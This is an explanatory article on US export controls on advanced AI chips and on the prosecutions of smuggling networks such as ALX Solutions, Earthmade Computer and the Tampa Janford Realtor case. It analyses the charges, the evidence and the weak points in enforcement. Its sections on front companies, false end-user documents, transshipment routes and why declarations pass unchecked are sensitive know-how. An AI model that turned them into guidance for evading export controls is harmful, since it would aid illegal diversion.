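# Criminal prosecutions of AI chip smuggling networks since 2023

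## The export rules, the offences and the agencies that enforce them

AI chip smuggling is the shipment of advanced processors, mostly to China, in breach of United States export controls. These processors, also called graphics processing units (GPUs), train and run AI models. The chips in the criminal cases so far are nearly always Nvidia's A100, H100, H200, B200 or B300. Most travel inside AI servers, which commonly hold eight chips each. The United States began to restrict these exports in 2022. Since 2025, prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have charged people with deceiving suppliers or officials so that servers could go to undeclared buyers, and Malaysia has seized shipments and opened its own inquiries. Courts have convicted few of the defendants, and most of what the public knows about the schemes comes from prosecutors' allegations.

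Such schemes centre on diversion, which means sending goods to a user or country other than the one the buyer declared. Typically, an intermediary orders servers in its own name, tells the supplier they will stay in a data centre in, say, Kuala Lumpur, and passes them to the real customer. Moving them through a third country on the way is called transshipment. Using an intermediary or transshipping goods is not illegal in itself, and for most of the period the cases cover, the first sale often needed no licence.

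### Which chips, and which countries

In late August 2022 the US government notified Nvidia and its rival AMD that certain chips would need a licence for China, according to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*, a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered both the chips and the computers that contain them, so shipping the chips inside a complete server does not avoid the controls.

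The rule defines a controlled chip by what it can do. The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

$$\text{TPP} \approx \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bit length}$$

An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800. The faster H100 was well above it. In 2022 the control applied only if a chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, dropped the connection test and set simpler thresholds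 that covered those versions too.

BIS justified the controls by citing the use of such chips in weapons design, military modernisation and surveillance. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why BIS did not limit the controls to the Chinese armed forces: under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", the military has access to the best commercial AI technology, so a control on military buyers alone would not work. The restriction therefore covers civilian companies in China, such as the maker of a video app, as well as weapons laboratories, and prosecutors do not have to show any military use.

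The 2022 rule left an opening for diversion because it applied only to China, which for export purposes includes Hong Kong, and to Macau, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) soon added. The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also on either of two lists of closer partners. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The other two groups include much of the Middle East and Central Asia, as well as Vietnam. BIS set a presumption of denial for applications to ship to D:5 countries and Macau, and a presumption of approval for most of the rest.

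Singapore and Malaysia were not among the destinations that required a licence. A supplier could send H100 servers to a Malaysian company in Malaysia without approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), subject to two conditions, one of which concerned ownership. Since November 2023 a sale has needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buyer itself is. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* restated this rule on 31 May 2026, after exporters had asked whether it still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* warned exporters that a delivery address in Singapore or Malaysia does not determine whether a sale needs a licence.

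The other condition was knowledge. A supplier who knew that the servers were going on to China could not treat the sale as a Malaysian one. US controls still apply after goods leave the United States, so an onward shipment is a "reexport" and needs the same licence as a direct one. The "foreign direct product" rule also extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made goods that depend on US technology, such as the Nvidia processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Sending a server from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to Shenzhen can therefore break US law even if the server never enters the United States.

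An honest Malaysian order and a diversion look the same at the point of purchase. The difference is whether the buyer told the truth about the user and the destination. Most of the evidence in the cases concerns whether the buyer did and, if not, who knew.

### From the Diffusion Rule to the rules now in force

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to close the gap by publishing the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost anywhere in the world. In May 2025, under President Trump, the agency announced that it would not enforce the rule. For much of the following eighteen months, a sale to Malaysia formally required a licence, but in practice sellers needed one only if the buyer had a Chinese parent company.

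The next change loosened the controls. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's rule is narrower than that announcement suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, kept the licence requirement and changed only how officials review applications, from a presumption of denial to a case-by-case decision. The new policy applies to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, qualifies, but the B200, at about 36,000, does not.

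The easier review comes with heavy conditions. A laboratory in the United States, independent of both parties, must test a sample of each shipment. Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers. The recipient must screen those who use the chips remotely, and the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order. Most important for the criminal cases, the easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for reexports from third countries. Sending an H200 to China through Malaysia without a licence was illegal before January 2026 and still is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* nonetheless holds that the policy creates ambiguity and enforcement problems. The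 argument that lawful sales undercut prosecutions over the same chip comes up in the Houston warehouse case.

Little lawful trade remains. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped, without explaining why. Washington had approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, but Beijing restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. The licensing policy has not changed.

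The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap in Southeast Asia in November 2026. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it describes as countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The Commerce Department also reserved the option of import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect on publication on the 19th. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November and uses "super intelligence" because an executive order has replaced "artificial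 intelligence" with that term in federal documents.

The same rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and, for the first time, restricted the renting of chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence.

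Before that date renting was mostly lawful. The law firm Wiley Rein explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had taken the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that remote computing was not an export. Chinese companies made use of this. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* described how iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company on a US blacklist, rented access to A100s through third parties. Evidence that a Chinese company used chips in Malaysia therefore does not by itself show that anyone smuggled them. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's claims about the legality of some earlier rental arrangements "contestable", so the view of which ones were lawful may still change.

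As of early December 2026, an exporter therefore needs a licence to supply China, Macau, the other countries on the D lists, the five newly named countries (with the American exemption), and any buyer anywhere with a Chinese parent company. But the prosecutions concern earlier conduct, and courts judge an export by the rule in force on the day it took place. In a case over a 2024 shipment to Malaysia, the licence the exporter lacked is the one for China.

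### The charges and what they require

American prosecutors usually start with charges under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the BIS rules, and add others based on the defendants' paperwork, payments or efforts to conceal the scheme.

| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term per count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export Control Reform Act violation, or conspiracy to commit one | A wilful export, reexport or transfer without the required licence, or a wilful agreement to make one | 20 years |
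| Smuggling goods from the United States | Export of goods contrary to law, or buying, selling, hiding or moving them beforehand, in the knowledge that the export would be unlawful | 10 years |
| False export filing | Knowingly giving false or misleading information in the electronic declaration for a shipment | 5 years |
| Money laundering | In its usual form here, sending money into or out of the United States with intent to promote a listed crime such as smuggling | 20 years |
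| Obstruction | Corruptly impeding an official proceeding, or destroying or falsifying records in order to impede a federal investigation | 20 years |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | An agreement to obstruct the work of a government agency by deceit, and at least one act to carry it out | 5 years |

The Export Control Reform Act also allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Judges seldom impose sentences close to the maximum prison terms quoted in press releases.

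Wilfulness is the hardest element to prove. In *Bryan v. United States*, a 1998 case about unlicensed gun dealing, the Supreme Court held that a person acts wilfully if they know their conduct is unlawful, even if they don't know which law forbids it. Courts have applied the same standard to export crimes. Prosecutors need not show that a defendant had read the BIS thresholds or could name the right country group, but it is not enough to prove that the chips reached China or that the defendant was careless. A trader who honestly believed a customer's story about a Malaysian data centre has committed no crime under the Act, even if the belief was foolish.

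Direct proof of what a defendant knew is rare, so prosecutors infer it from behaviour, such as false names on invoices, messages about avoiding inspection, or a defendant's reply to a supplier's email explaining the restriction. The conspiracy charge also makes their task easier because it covers the agreement to smuggle, even if the chips never left the warehouse. The money laundering charge in the table can apply to lawfully earned money, such as a payment from a Chinese customer's ordinary revenue, if the purpose of the payment was to fund the smuggling.

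BIS can also fine a company or bar it from receiving US exports on its own, without a criminal court. It has to meet a lower standard of proof than prosecutors do and generally doesn't have to show intent, so this route suits a supplier that was negligent but not complicit.

Other countries do not enforce American export law as such. Prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan have instead charged people with fraud or making false statements, and Malaysia has had its own permit rule for US-made AI chips since July 2025.

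### What a charge establishes

A US case often starts with a complaint, which is a federal agent's sworn written account of the evidence. A magistrate judge decides whether it shows probable cause, a reasonable basis to believe that the person committed a crime. Complaints are often the most detailed public documents in a case, with quoted messages and shipping records, but they contain only the evidence the government selected.

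A grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens can issue an indictment if at least 12 of them agree. The standard is again probable cause. The grand jury meets in secret and normally hears only the prosecution, so an indictment is a formal decision to proceed, usually made before the defence has had a chance to challenge the evidence. If a defendant has already agreed to plead guilty, prosecutors commonly file an "information" instead, which needs no grand jury.

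A defendant who pleads guilty admits the elements of particular counts, and the judge must find that facts support them. Those admissions bind only that defendant and do not prove the case against anyone else in the network. Any dropped counts remain allegations. A guilty verdict requires a unanimous jury to find every element proven beyond reasonable doubt, after the defence has had a chance to challenge the evidence. Very few of the chip cases have reached a jury verdict.

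### The Strike Force and the long wait for a first case

On 16 February 2023, four months after the first chip rule, the Justice and Commerce Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to keep adversary states from acquiring advanced technology. The Justice Department's National Security Division and BIS jointly lead it. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of the immigration and customs service, were members from the start, and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service joined later. Fourteen US attorneys' offices in twelve metropolitan areas, including Los Angeles, Houston, San Jose and New York, formed local teams of prosecutors and agents to carry out the strike force's work.

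It announced its first five cases together in May 2023, and none was about AI chips. Two concerned procurement networks for Russia, two concerned software engineers whom prosecutors accused of taking source code for the benefit of Chinese companies, and one concerned a Chinese supplier of materials for Iranian missiles. By its first anniversary, the total had reached fourteen.

The first publicly known US prosecution over smuggled AI chips, against two people behind a reseller near Los Angeles, came in early August 2025, almost 34 months after the October 2022 rule. Singapore had brought its fraud charges that February. Part of the delay is normal, since export investigations are slow and complaints can stay sealed for months. But researchers had been describing Chinese purchases through intermediaries well before then. CSIS, for example, noted accusations that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company,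 had bought restricted components that way. The absence of charges before 2025 is therefore poor evidence that little smuggling was going on.

The Trump administration disbanded several specialised Justice Department teams in February 2025, including the one that pursued Russian oligarchs' assets, but did not name the Strike Force among them. It is unclear how far the Strike Force still operates as a distinct unit in 2026. The US attorneys' offices and the National Security Division have the power to bring charges in chip cases with or without it.

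### How BIS checks on a buyer

BIS has special agents who can carry out searches and make arrests inside the United States. It also posts export control officers to embassies and consulates abroad, where they have no police powers. In the mid-2020s there were about a dozen of these officers worldwide, and for years a single officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The bureau's budget, which also pays for writing rules and handling licences, was $191 million in fiscal 2024, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for fiscal 2026. The licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in one quarter were worth ten times the 2026 budget.

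Private companies usually make the first check on a buyer. Before shipping, a server maker or distributor may ask for an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the goods, where and for what, with a promise not to pass them on. BIS also gives exporters a list of warning signs, and in 2023 it added five "red flags" for advanced chips. A dishonest buyer can easily sign a false certificate, but the dated, signed document can later help to show that the supplier was deceived and that the signatory knew the destination mattered.

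BIS uses end-use checks to see whether a buyer is genuine before it grants a licence, or whether goods are at the location listed in the paperwork after delivery. It carries out more than a thousand a year, across all kinds of controlled goods. Analysts in Washington choose which transactions to check from licence files, export declarations and tips. An officer then arranges a visit, usually with the host government's knowledge, compares the equipment and its serial numbers with the sales records, and asks what the equipment is for.

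For most of the period, analysts had few records to help them choose which sites to visit in Southeast Asia. Sales that needed no licence left no licence file, and servers shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia left no US export declaration. Officers visit with the company's consent, often after giving notice, and see only what is on the racks that day. The company can pack up the servers within hours of the visit.

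When an end-use check fails or cannot take place, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exporters wary and removes some exemptions, or on the Entity List, which requires a licence for essentially all US goods. Chinese officials had long delayed such checks, and on the day of the first chip rule BIS gave itself the power to move a company from the Unverified List to the Entity List for a "sustained lack of cooperation" by the host government, as ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022) reported. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities* lists evasive or misleading behaviour during end-use checks among the grounds for one round of Entity List additions, which included companies in Malaysia and Singapore.

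## Two Los Angeles resellers: ALX Solutions and Earthmade Computer

The first publicly known American prosecution over smuggled AI chips involved ALX Solutions, a small computer reseller in El Monte, east of Los Angeles. Fourteen months later, prosecutors in the same district charged the owner of Earthmade Computer, a reseller a few miles away in City of Industry, over a much larger sum. The alleged method was nearly the same. Each company ordered servers or chips from American manufacturers, gave them false information about the customers, and shipped the goods to Singapore or Malaysia, from where they went on to China.

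An American reseller is useful to smugglers because the first sale looks domestic. A sale from a server maker in San Jose to a company in El Monte is not itself an export and needs no licence. The reseller then becomes the exporter and decides what to write on the customs paperwork. The manufacturer can ask where the goods are going next, but it relies heavily on the reseller's answer.

### ALX Solutions

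On 5 August 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced a complaint against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, two 28-year-old Chinese nationals. The complaint alleges that they used ALX to export controlled chips to China without a licence from October 2022 to July 2025. The only charge is a violation of the Export Control Reform Act.

ALX opened in October 2022, just as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its first chip rule, and prosecutors pointed to the timing. The timing alone is weak evidence, since an honest reseller could have opened in the same month. PC Gamer described ALX as a three-person company in which Geng handled the finances and Yang held the title of secretary.

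ALX's purchases were large for a company of its size. Between August 2023 and July 2024 it bought more than 200 H100s from the server maker Super Micro Computer and said the customers were in Singapore and Japan, according to the agent's affidavit, as reported in Devdiscourse's *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips*. One invoice, for about $28.4 million, listed a Singapore company as the recipient. The servers in the Earthmade case cost about $280,000 each at around the same time. At that price, the invoice would have covered roughly 100 servers, or 800 chips if each server held the usual eight. Either the invoice included other equipment or ALX bought far more than 200 H100s.

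Prosecutors also accuse ALX of exporting the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sells to gamers. The H100 needed a licence for China throughout the period, but the 2022 rule did not cover the 4090 because it applied only to chips with fast connections to other chips. The 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, so it came under the controls when BIS dropped the connection test in November 2023, and a card that reached China before then is not evidence of this offence.

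A US export control officer in Singapore tried to verify the customer on the $28.4 million invoice. According to the affidavit, the officer could not find the company at its stated address or confirm that the goods had arrived in Singapore. *Chinese nationals accused of bypassing US export controls on AI chips* (2025) also reported that US officers could not confirm ALX's account of its Singapore customers.

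This is good evidence that Super Micro received false information, but it doesn't show where the servers went, only that they were not at that address. The defence could also argue that the company closed or moved between the order and the visit, or that a broker invented the customer and deceived ALX too. Press accounts of the complaint do not make clear whether the officer's check started the investigation or agents already suspected ALX and asked for it.

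The shipping records made the innocent explanations less likely. Prosecutors cite a December 2024 shipment, which ALX allegedly labelled falsely, and at least 20 earlier ones. The listed recipients were shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Such companies move other people's goods and have no obvious use for an H100, so the actual customer was probably someone else.

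Bank records suggest that ALX received no money from the companies it said it was exporting to. Companies in Hong Kong and mainland China paid it instead, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024.

Around the time of the arrests, agents searched the ALX office and seized the defendants' phones. Until then, the case for intent rested mostly on inference from the missing customer, the freight forwarders and the payments. According to PC Gamer, the phones held messages about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia. If the government has described these messages fairly, they are close to direct proof that the defendants knew the exports were illegal. But the Justice Department paraphrased the messages when it announced the case, including the stated purpose "to evade U.S. export laws," so a jury would need to see what Geng and Yang wrote.

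In response to the arrests, Nvidia called smuggling a "nonstarter" and said it provides no service or support for diverted products. If the allegations are true, a three-person company still managed to smuggle chips for almost three years.

Agents arrested Yang on 2 August 2025, and Geng surrendered later that day. A magistrate judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond and set a detention hearing for Yang on 12 August. Neither entered a plea at the first appearance, and the judge scheduled the arraignment for 11 September. The reports from that week include no defence from either of them and do not cover the arraignment or anything later. The account above rests on an agent's affidavit, not on an admission or a court's finding.

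### Earthmade Computer

Agents arrested Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, 38, also known as Yiu Kong Lui, on 1 October 2026, two days after a grand jury indicted him. The indictment has three counts: conspiracy to violate the export control law, smuggling goods out of the United States, and conspiracy to launder money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) valued the servers at over $300 million.

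MyNewsLA's *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) is the fullest press account of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others, whom the press accounts do not name, bought servers through Earthmade and gave the manufacturers false documents naming permitted end users in places that needed no licence. They allege that the servers then went to countries including Malaysia and Singapore, and from there to China.

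Prosecutors describe one order in some detail:

- In January 2024 Lui allegedly sent an American manufacturer a purchase order for 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million.
- Lui and a co-conspirator arranged to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list indicated that they contained controlled GPUs that could not go to China without a licence.
- In March 2024 a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

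The order averaged about $281,000 per server, a plausible price for a machine with eight H100s. At that price, $300 million would have bought around 1,070 servers containing some 8,500 chips. This estimate is rough because the public accounts do not give the chip model or the total number of servers. The one order that prosecutors describe in detail makes up about 2.5 per cent of the alleged value. They will presumably offer records for the rest at trial, but the public has not seen them.

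The packing list, which carries a warning about China, is evidence against Lui personally if prosecutors can show that Lui read it. Lui would then have trouble claiming ignorance of the restriction, but the list does not show that Lui knew these servers were going to China.

The March email fills that gap, at least for the 27 servers. It is unusual evidence because smugglers do not normally tell a government official that the goods went to the forbidden destination. The press accounts do not explain why the co-conspirator did so, or whether the official had asked. Lawyers could also dispute whether the email is admissible at trial. Under the federal rules of evidence, prosecutors can use one conspirator's statement against another if the speaker made it during the conspiracy and to further it. A defence lawyer could argue that an admission to an official did nothing to further a secret scheme.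 Prosecutors might reply that it was meant to satisfy an inquiry so that the trade could continue, or they might call the email's writer as a witness.

The buyer's identity is also unclear. Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence division, said in the Justice Department's announcement that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. Press accounts of the indictment mention only an unnamed "China-based buyer" for the 27 servers. Prosecutors don't have to prove a sale to the Chinese government, but until they name a buyer, Rozhavsky's statement is an allegation without public evidence.

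The manufacturer is also unnamed. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, found a wide range of Supermicro-based servers and a single Dell model on Earthmade's website. This suggests who the company's usual suppliers are, but it does not establish who made the servers in this case.

Neither account of the indictment discloses what started the investigation. The FBI thanked partners in government and the private sector, which may mean that a supplier or a bank reported something, but officials routinely thank partners in such announcements. The email to the Malaysian official may also have prompted the investigation. If so, the response was slow, since payments to Earthmade continued until October 2024, seven months after the email, and the arrest came two years after that. It is equally possible that American agents found the email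 much later, in a search of someone's account.

Kovar sought comment from Earthmade and Lui but reached only a recorded message. News reports up to early December 2026 don't mention a plea, bail decision, trial date or defence.

### Why the paperwork could pass at the border

Before a valuable shipment leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files an electronic declaration. It lists the contents and their value, the export control classification, the foreign recipient, the country of ultimate destination, and either a licence number or a code meaning that no licence is needed. Customs officers cannot check most of these entries. They use the declarations, along with tips and software, to choose a small share of shipments to examine.

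An exporter sending H100 servers to Kuala Lumpur in January 2024 could describe them truthfully, give the correct classification and enter the code for "no licence required". These entries would be consistent, because BIS did not require a licence for a Malaysian customer without a Chinese parent. Opening the crates in Los Angeles would have shown that the contents matched the packing list, but it could not have revealed the alleged lie, which concerned what would happen to the servers after they reached Malaysia.

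This differs from smuggling drugs or weapons, where finding the goods is usually enough to reveal the crime. Here the goods could leave openly, so the exporter had little reason to hide them, and it is a little puzzling that ALX allegedly mislabelled the December 2024 shipment. A duller description might have drawn less attention from the software, but unlike an honest one, it risked discovery if anyone opened the boxes.

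Another weakness in the ALX declarations was that the recipients, according to prosecutors, were freight forwarders. BIS has long told exporters to be suspicious when a forwarder appears as a product's final destination. An analyst could have spotted this from the export records alone. It would not have been enough for a charge, because forwarders often receive goods for real customers and a careless clerk may enter the forwarder's name in the wrong field, but it would have been a good reason to ask ALX who the customer was.

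Under the rule of November 2026, a customs declaration for sending the same servers to Malaysia must now include a licence number unless an exemption applies. A reseller can still lie to get a licence, but BIS reviews the application before the goods leave.

### Who paid, and who was supposed to receive the goods

In an ordinary sale, the consignee (the company that receives the servers) or a related company pays for them. In the ALX case, the consignees were in Singapore and Malaysia, but the money came from Hong Kong and mainland China. Prosecutors treat this mismatch as a sign that the payers were the real customers.

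The $1 million payment would have given an honest exporter reason to stop and ask questions, although a third party can have innocent reasons to pay. Groups of companies often keep their cash in a Hong Kong subsidiary, and Chinese firms use Hong Kong accounts to avoid delays in moving money out of the mainland. A Chinese company might also finance a data centre in Malaysia and rent the computing power, which was mostly lawful at the time. But a company that rents computing power normally pays the data centre and has no reason to pay a reseller in El Monte. If the Chinese payer was itself the buyer, the sale needed a licence even if the servers never left Malaysia, under a rule that took effect in November 2023, two months before the payment.

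The mismatch is most useful as evidence of what ALX knew. Super Micro could see that ALX was paying for the servers, but not who was paying ALX. The bank could see the transfers from China but not necessarily the shipping papers, and the export declaration has no field for the payer. ALX had both the payment and shipping records. In a company of three people, whoever listed a consignee in Singapore or Malaysia was probably the same person who received the money from China, or a close colleague. Since Geng handled the finances, the payments are more direct evidence of what Geng knew than of what Yang knew, at least until the phone messages are considered.

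The $1 million payment would have covered three or four servers at the Earthmade price, but the public accounts do not link it to any shipment. To prove an illegal export, prosecutors need to connect the money to an invoice, the invoice to serial numbers or a shipment, and the shipment to China. A conspiracy charge would require proof of an agreement rather than a completed export, but the complaint against Geng and Yang charges the violation itself. The bank records therefore strongly support the messages and the failed check in Singapore, but would make a weak case on their own.

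The payments in the Earthmade case were quite different. According to the indictment, the company received more than $176 million between January and October 2024 from two companies in Malaysia, the country to which it sent the 27 servers. A bank or auditor comparing the payer's country with the declared destination would have found no mismatch. If a Chinese customer supplied the money, it presumably reached the Malaysian companies first, through accounts that an American investigator cannot simply subpoena.

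Kovar calls the two payers shipping companies, while *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* describes them only as companies involved in the shipments. If they were freight companies, a closer look might still have raised the question of why they paid for the cargo, since a freight company earns its living by charging for transport and would have no reason to buy the goods. A trading company may well buy $176 million of servers and arrange the transport too. The accounts also leave open whether either company was the consignee on Earthmade's paperwork and where the rest of the alleged $300 million came from, though some of it may have arrived in 2023, before the period that the $176 million figure covers.

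The laundering charge depends on the purpose of a payment, so prosecutors can use the $176 million in Malaysian payments without showing that the payer and the consignee were different companies. They still have to prove that the payments were for servers bound for China and that Lui knew it.

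## The Tampa case: a real estate company that bought chips

In a case from Tampa, Florida, the buyer was on paper a real estate company, unlike ALX and Earthmade, which sold computers and could order servers without looking odd. Prosecutors allege that the company, Janford Realtor, bought restricted Nvidia chips and sent them to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and that 400 A100s got through before law enforcement stopped two more exports. Chinese companies allegedly paid about $3.9 million, which is small for these cases, compared with more than $300 million in the Earthmade indictment.

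A court unsealed the indictment on 19 November 2025, and agents arrested four people that day in Florida, Alabama and California. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) gives the fullest official account of the charges, which cover a conspiracy from September 2023 to November 2025.

### The four defendants

Hon Ning Ho, 34, a US citizen born in Hong Kong and living in Tampa, faces the most counts. Prosecutors say Ho and Cham Li, 38, a Chinese national living in San Leandro, California, owned and controlled Janford. Ho was the company's registered agent, the person who receives its official mail, and Li was a manager, according to TechYes' *Nvidia china smuggling ai chips h200*. The Justice Department says Janford never took part in any real estate transactions. Axelbank reported in *Two Tampa men indicted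 for fencing advanced computer parts to China* that the company's Tampa office address was also fake.

Brian Raymond, 46, of Huntsville, Alabama, allegedly supplied chips to Ho. Fortune (2025) reported that the indictment describes Raymond as chief executive and sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. Janford paid this distributor nearly $2 million. Reporters found a Huntsville company called Bitworks on Raymond's LinkedIn profile. 256 Today's *Huntsville man arrested in scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* describes Bitworks as an AI infrastructure business. The profile makes Bitworks the obvious candidate, but the indictment does not name the distributor.

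Raymond was also about to join Corvex, an AI cloud company in Virginia that had listed Raymond as chief technology officer nine days before the arrest. Corvex said that it had no part in the alleged scheme, that Raymond had been a consultant, and that it had withdrawn the job offer.

Public accounts contain the least information about Jing Chen, 45, a Chinese national living in Tampa on a student visa. Axelbank reported that prosecutors accuse Ho and Chen of acquiring the chips from Raymond and sending them to other front companies abroad. Ho faces four counts of violating the Export Control Reform Act, presumably one for each export, while Raymond faces two and Li and Chen face one each. So prosecutors seem to link only Ho to every shipment, although they charge all four people with the conspiracy.

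Raymond's position differs from that of the others because the sales to Janford were domestic, and a supplier who honestly believed Janford was the final customer would have a real defence. The payments make that defence harder. According to Brodkin (2025), in *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China*, two Chinese companies wired money to Janford and to the Alabama company, and the conspirators allegedly paid each other commissions, or "kickbacks", on the sales. If some of the Chinese money went straight to the Alabama company, Raymond would have to explain why a Chinese company was paying for chips that a Florida realtor had ordered.

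### The four exports

The two completed exports took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. StratNews Global reported that they went through Malaysia. The A100 was old by then, as Nvidia had launched it in 2020 and replaced it with the H100 two years later, but it was still just above the control threshold and useful for training and running AI models. At Li's first appearance, federal prosecutor Noah Stern told a magistrate judge in Oakland that the chips were Nvidia's most advanced at the time of export. That was not true of the A100s that reached China, though it may have been roughly true of the H200s in the case.

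The third attempted export consisted of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supercomputers containing H100s. The modest sums in the case suggest that these were single servers with eight chips each, a type of machine HPE has also sold under its Cray supercomputer brand. The last export was to be 50 separate H200s. Both shipments were to travel through Thailand. The licensing rules for exports to Thailand were in practice the same as for Malaysia, so the change of route would not have made the paperwork any harder.

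If each HPE machine held eight H100s, law enforcement stopped 130 H100s and H200s, while 400 A100s were delivered. The two groups have about the same total processing performance (TPP), roughly 2 million each, because an H100 or H200 has about three times the TPP of an A100.

The $3.89 million in wires from China would not have paid for all of this. It would have covered the A100s alone at about $9,700 a chip, which was close to the market price. Ten H100 servers at the price Earthmade allegedly charged would have cost another $2.8 million, and the H200s would have added to that. Either the Chinese customers had not yet paid in full for the stopped orders, or some of the money came by a route that prosecutors have not described. Most of the money must have gone on chips, so Axelbank's report that the defendants "made nearly $4 million" can't refer to profit.

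### Contracts, letters and messages

Prosecutors allege that the group used fake contracts and shipping letters to hide where the chips were going. A contract with a company in Malaysia or Thailand gives a supplier or customs officer a reason for the shipment, and a shipping letter backs it up with a destination. The forgeries don't have to be good, because few people who read them in the United States will call the buyer in Bangkok, and if someone does, a front company there can answer.

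The Justice Department has not publicly explained who wrote the documents or what was false in each one. This matters for the individual defendants because a forged contract is much stronger evidence against the person who forged it than against a supplier who received it. The indictment, as quoted by ArcaMax, also accuses the four of using "various techniques to protect their anonymity", which could mean anything from false names to an encrypted messaging app.

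Stern told the judge in Oakland that Li had boasted in text messages of a father who "had engaged in similar business on behalf of the Chinese Communist Party" and who had ways to import the chips despite the export controls. Brodkin took this from a report in *Wired*. The boast may be untrue, and nobody has charged the father. That hardly matters to whether Li acted wilfully, because a person who brags about getting around the export controls knows that they exist. Still, Li's lawyers have not publicly responded to these messages, and a jury would need to see the whole exchange rather than a prosecutor's summary of it.

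The bank records affect more of the defendants. The indictment lists nine wire transfers, ranging from $237,248 to $1.15 million. Ho faces nine money laundering counts, which suggests one per wire, and Raymond faces seven. Li and Chen face only the charge of conspiring to launder money. The payers were in China, but the declared customers were in Southeast Asia, the same mismatch as in the ALX case.

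### How agents found the scheme

The last A100s left in January 2025. The Justice Department credits "law enforcement" with disrupting the two later attempts, the HPE and H200 exports, but does not explain how agents learned of them.

The government is asking the court for forfeiture of the 50 H200s, but its announcement does not mention forfeiture of the ten HPE machines. This probably means that agents seized the H200s, or at least know where they are, and that the HPE machines were never delivered. A seller may have cancelled that order after its own checks or at the request of agents, or the buyers may have been unable to raise the money.

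Several kinds of lead could have started the investigation:

- Janford's name on an export declaration for GPUs, which an analyst could find without leaving a desk.
- A report from a bank about large transfers from China to a small Florida company.
- A tip from a vendor. Raymond's company was not the only one that sold to the group, according to TechYes, and the others may have had no part in the scheme.
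- Messages or records from an investigation of somebody else.

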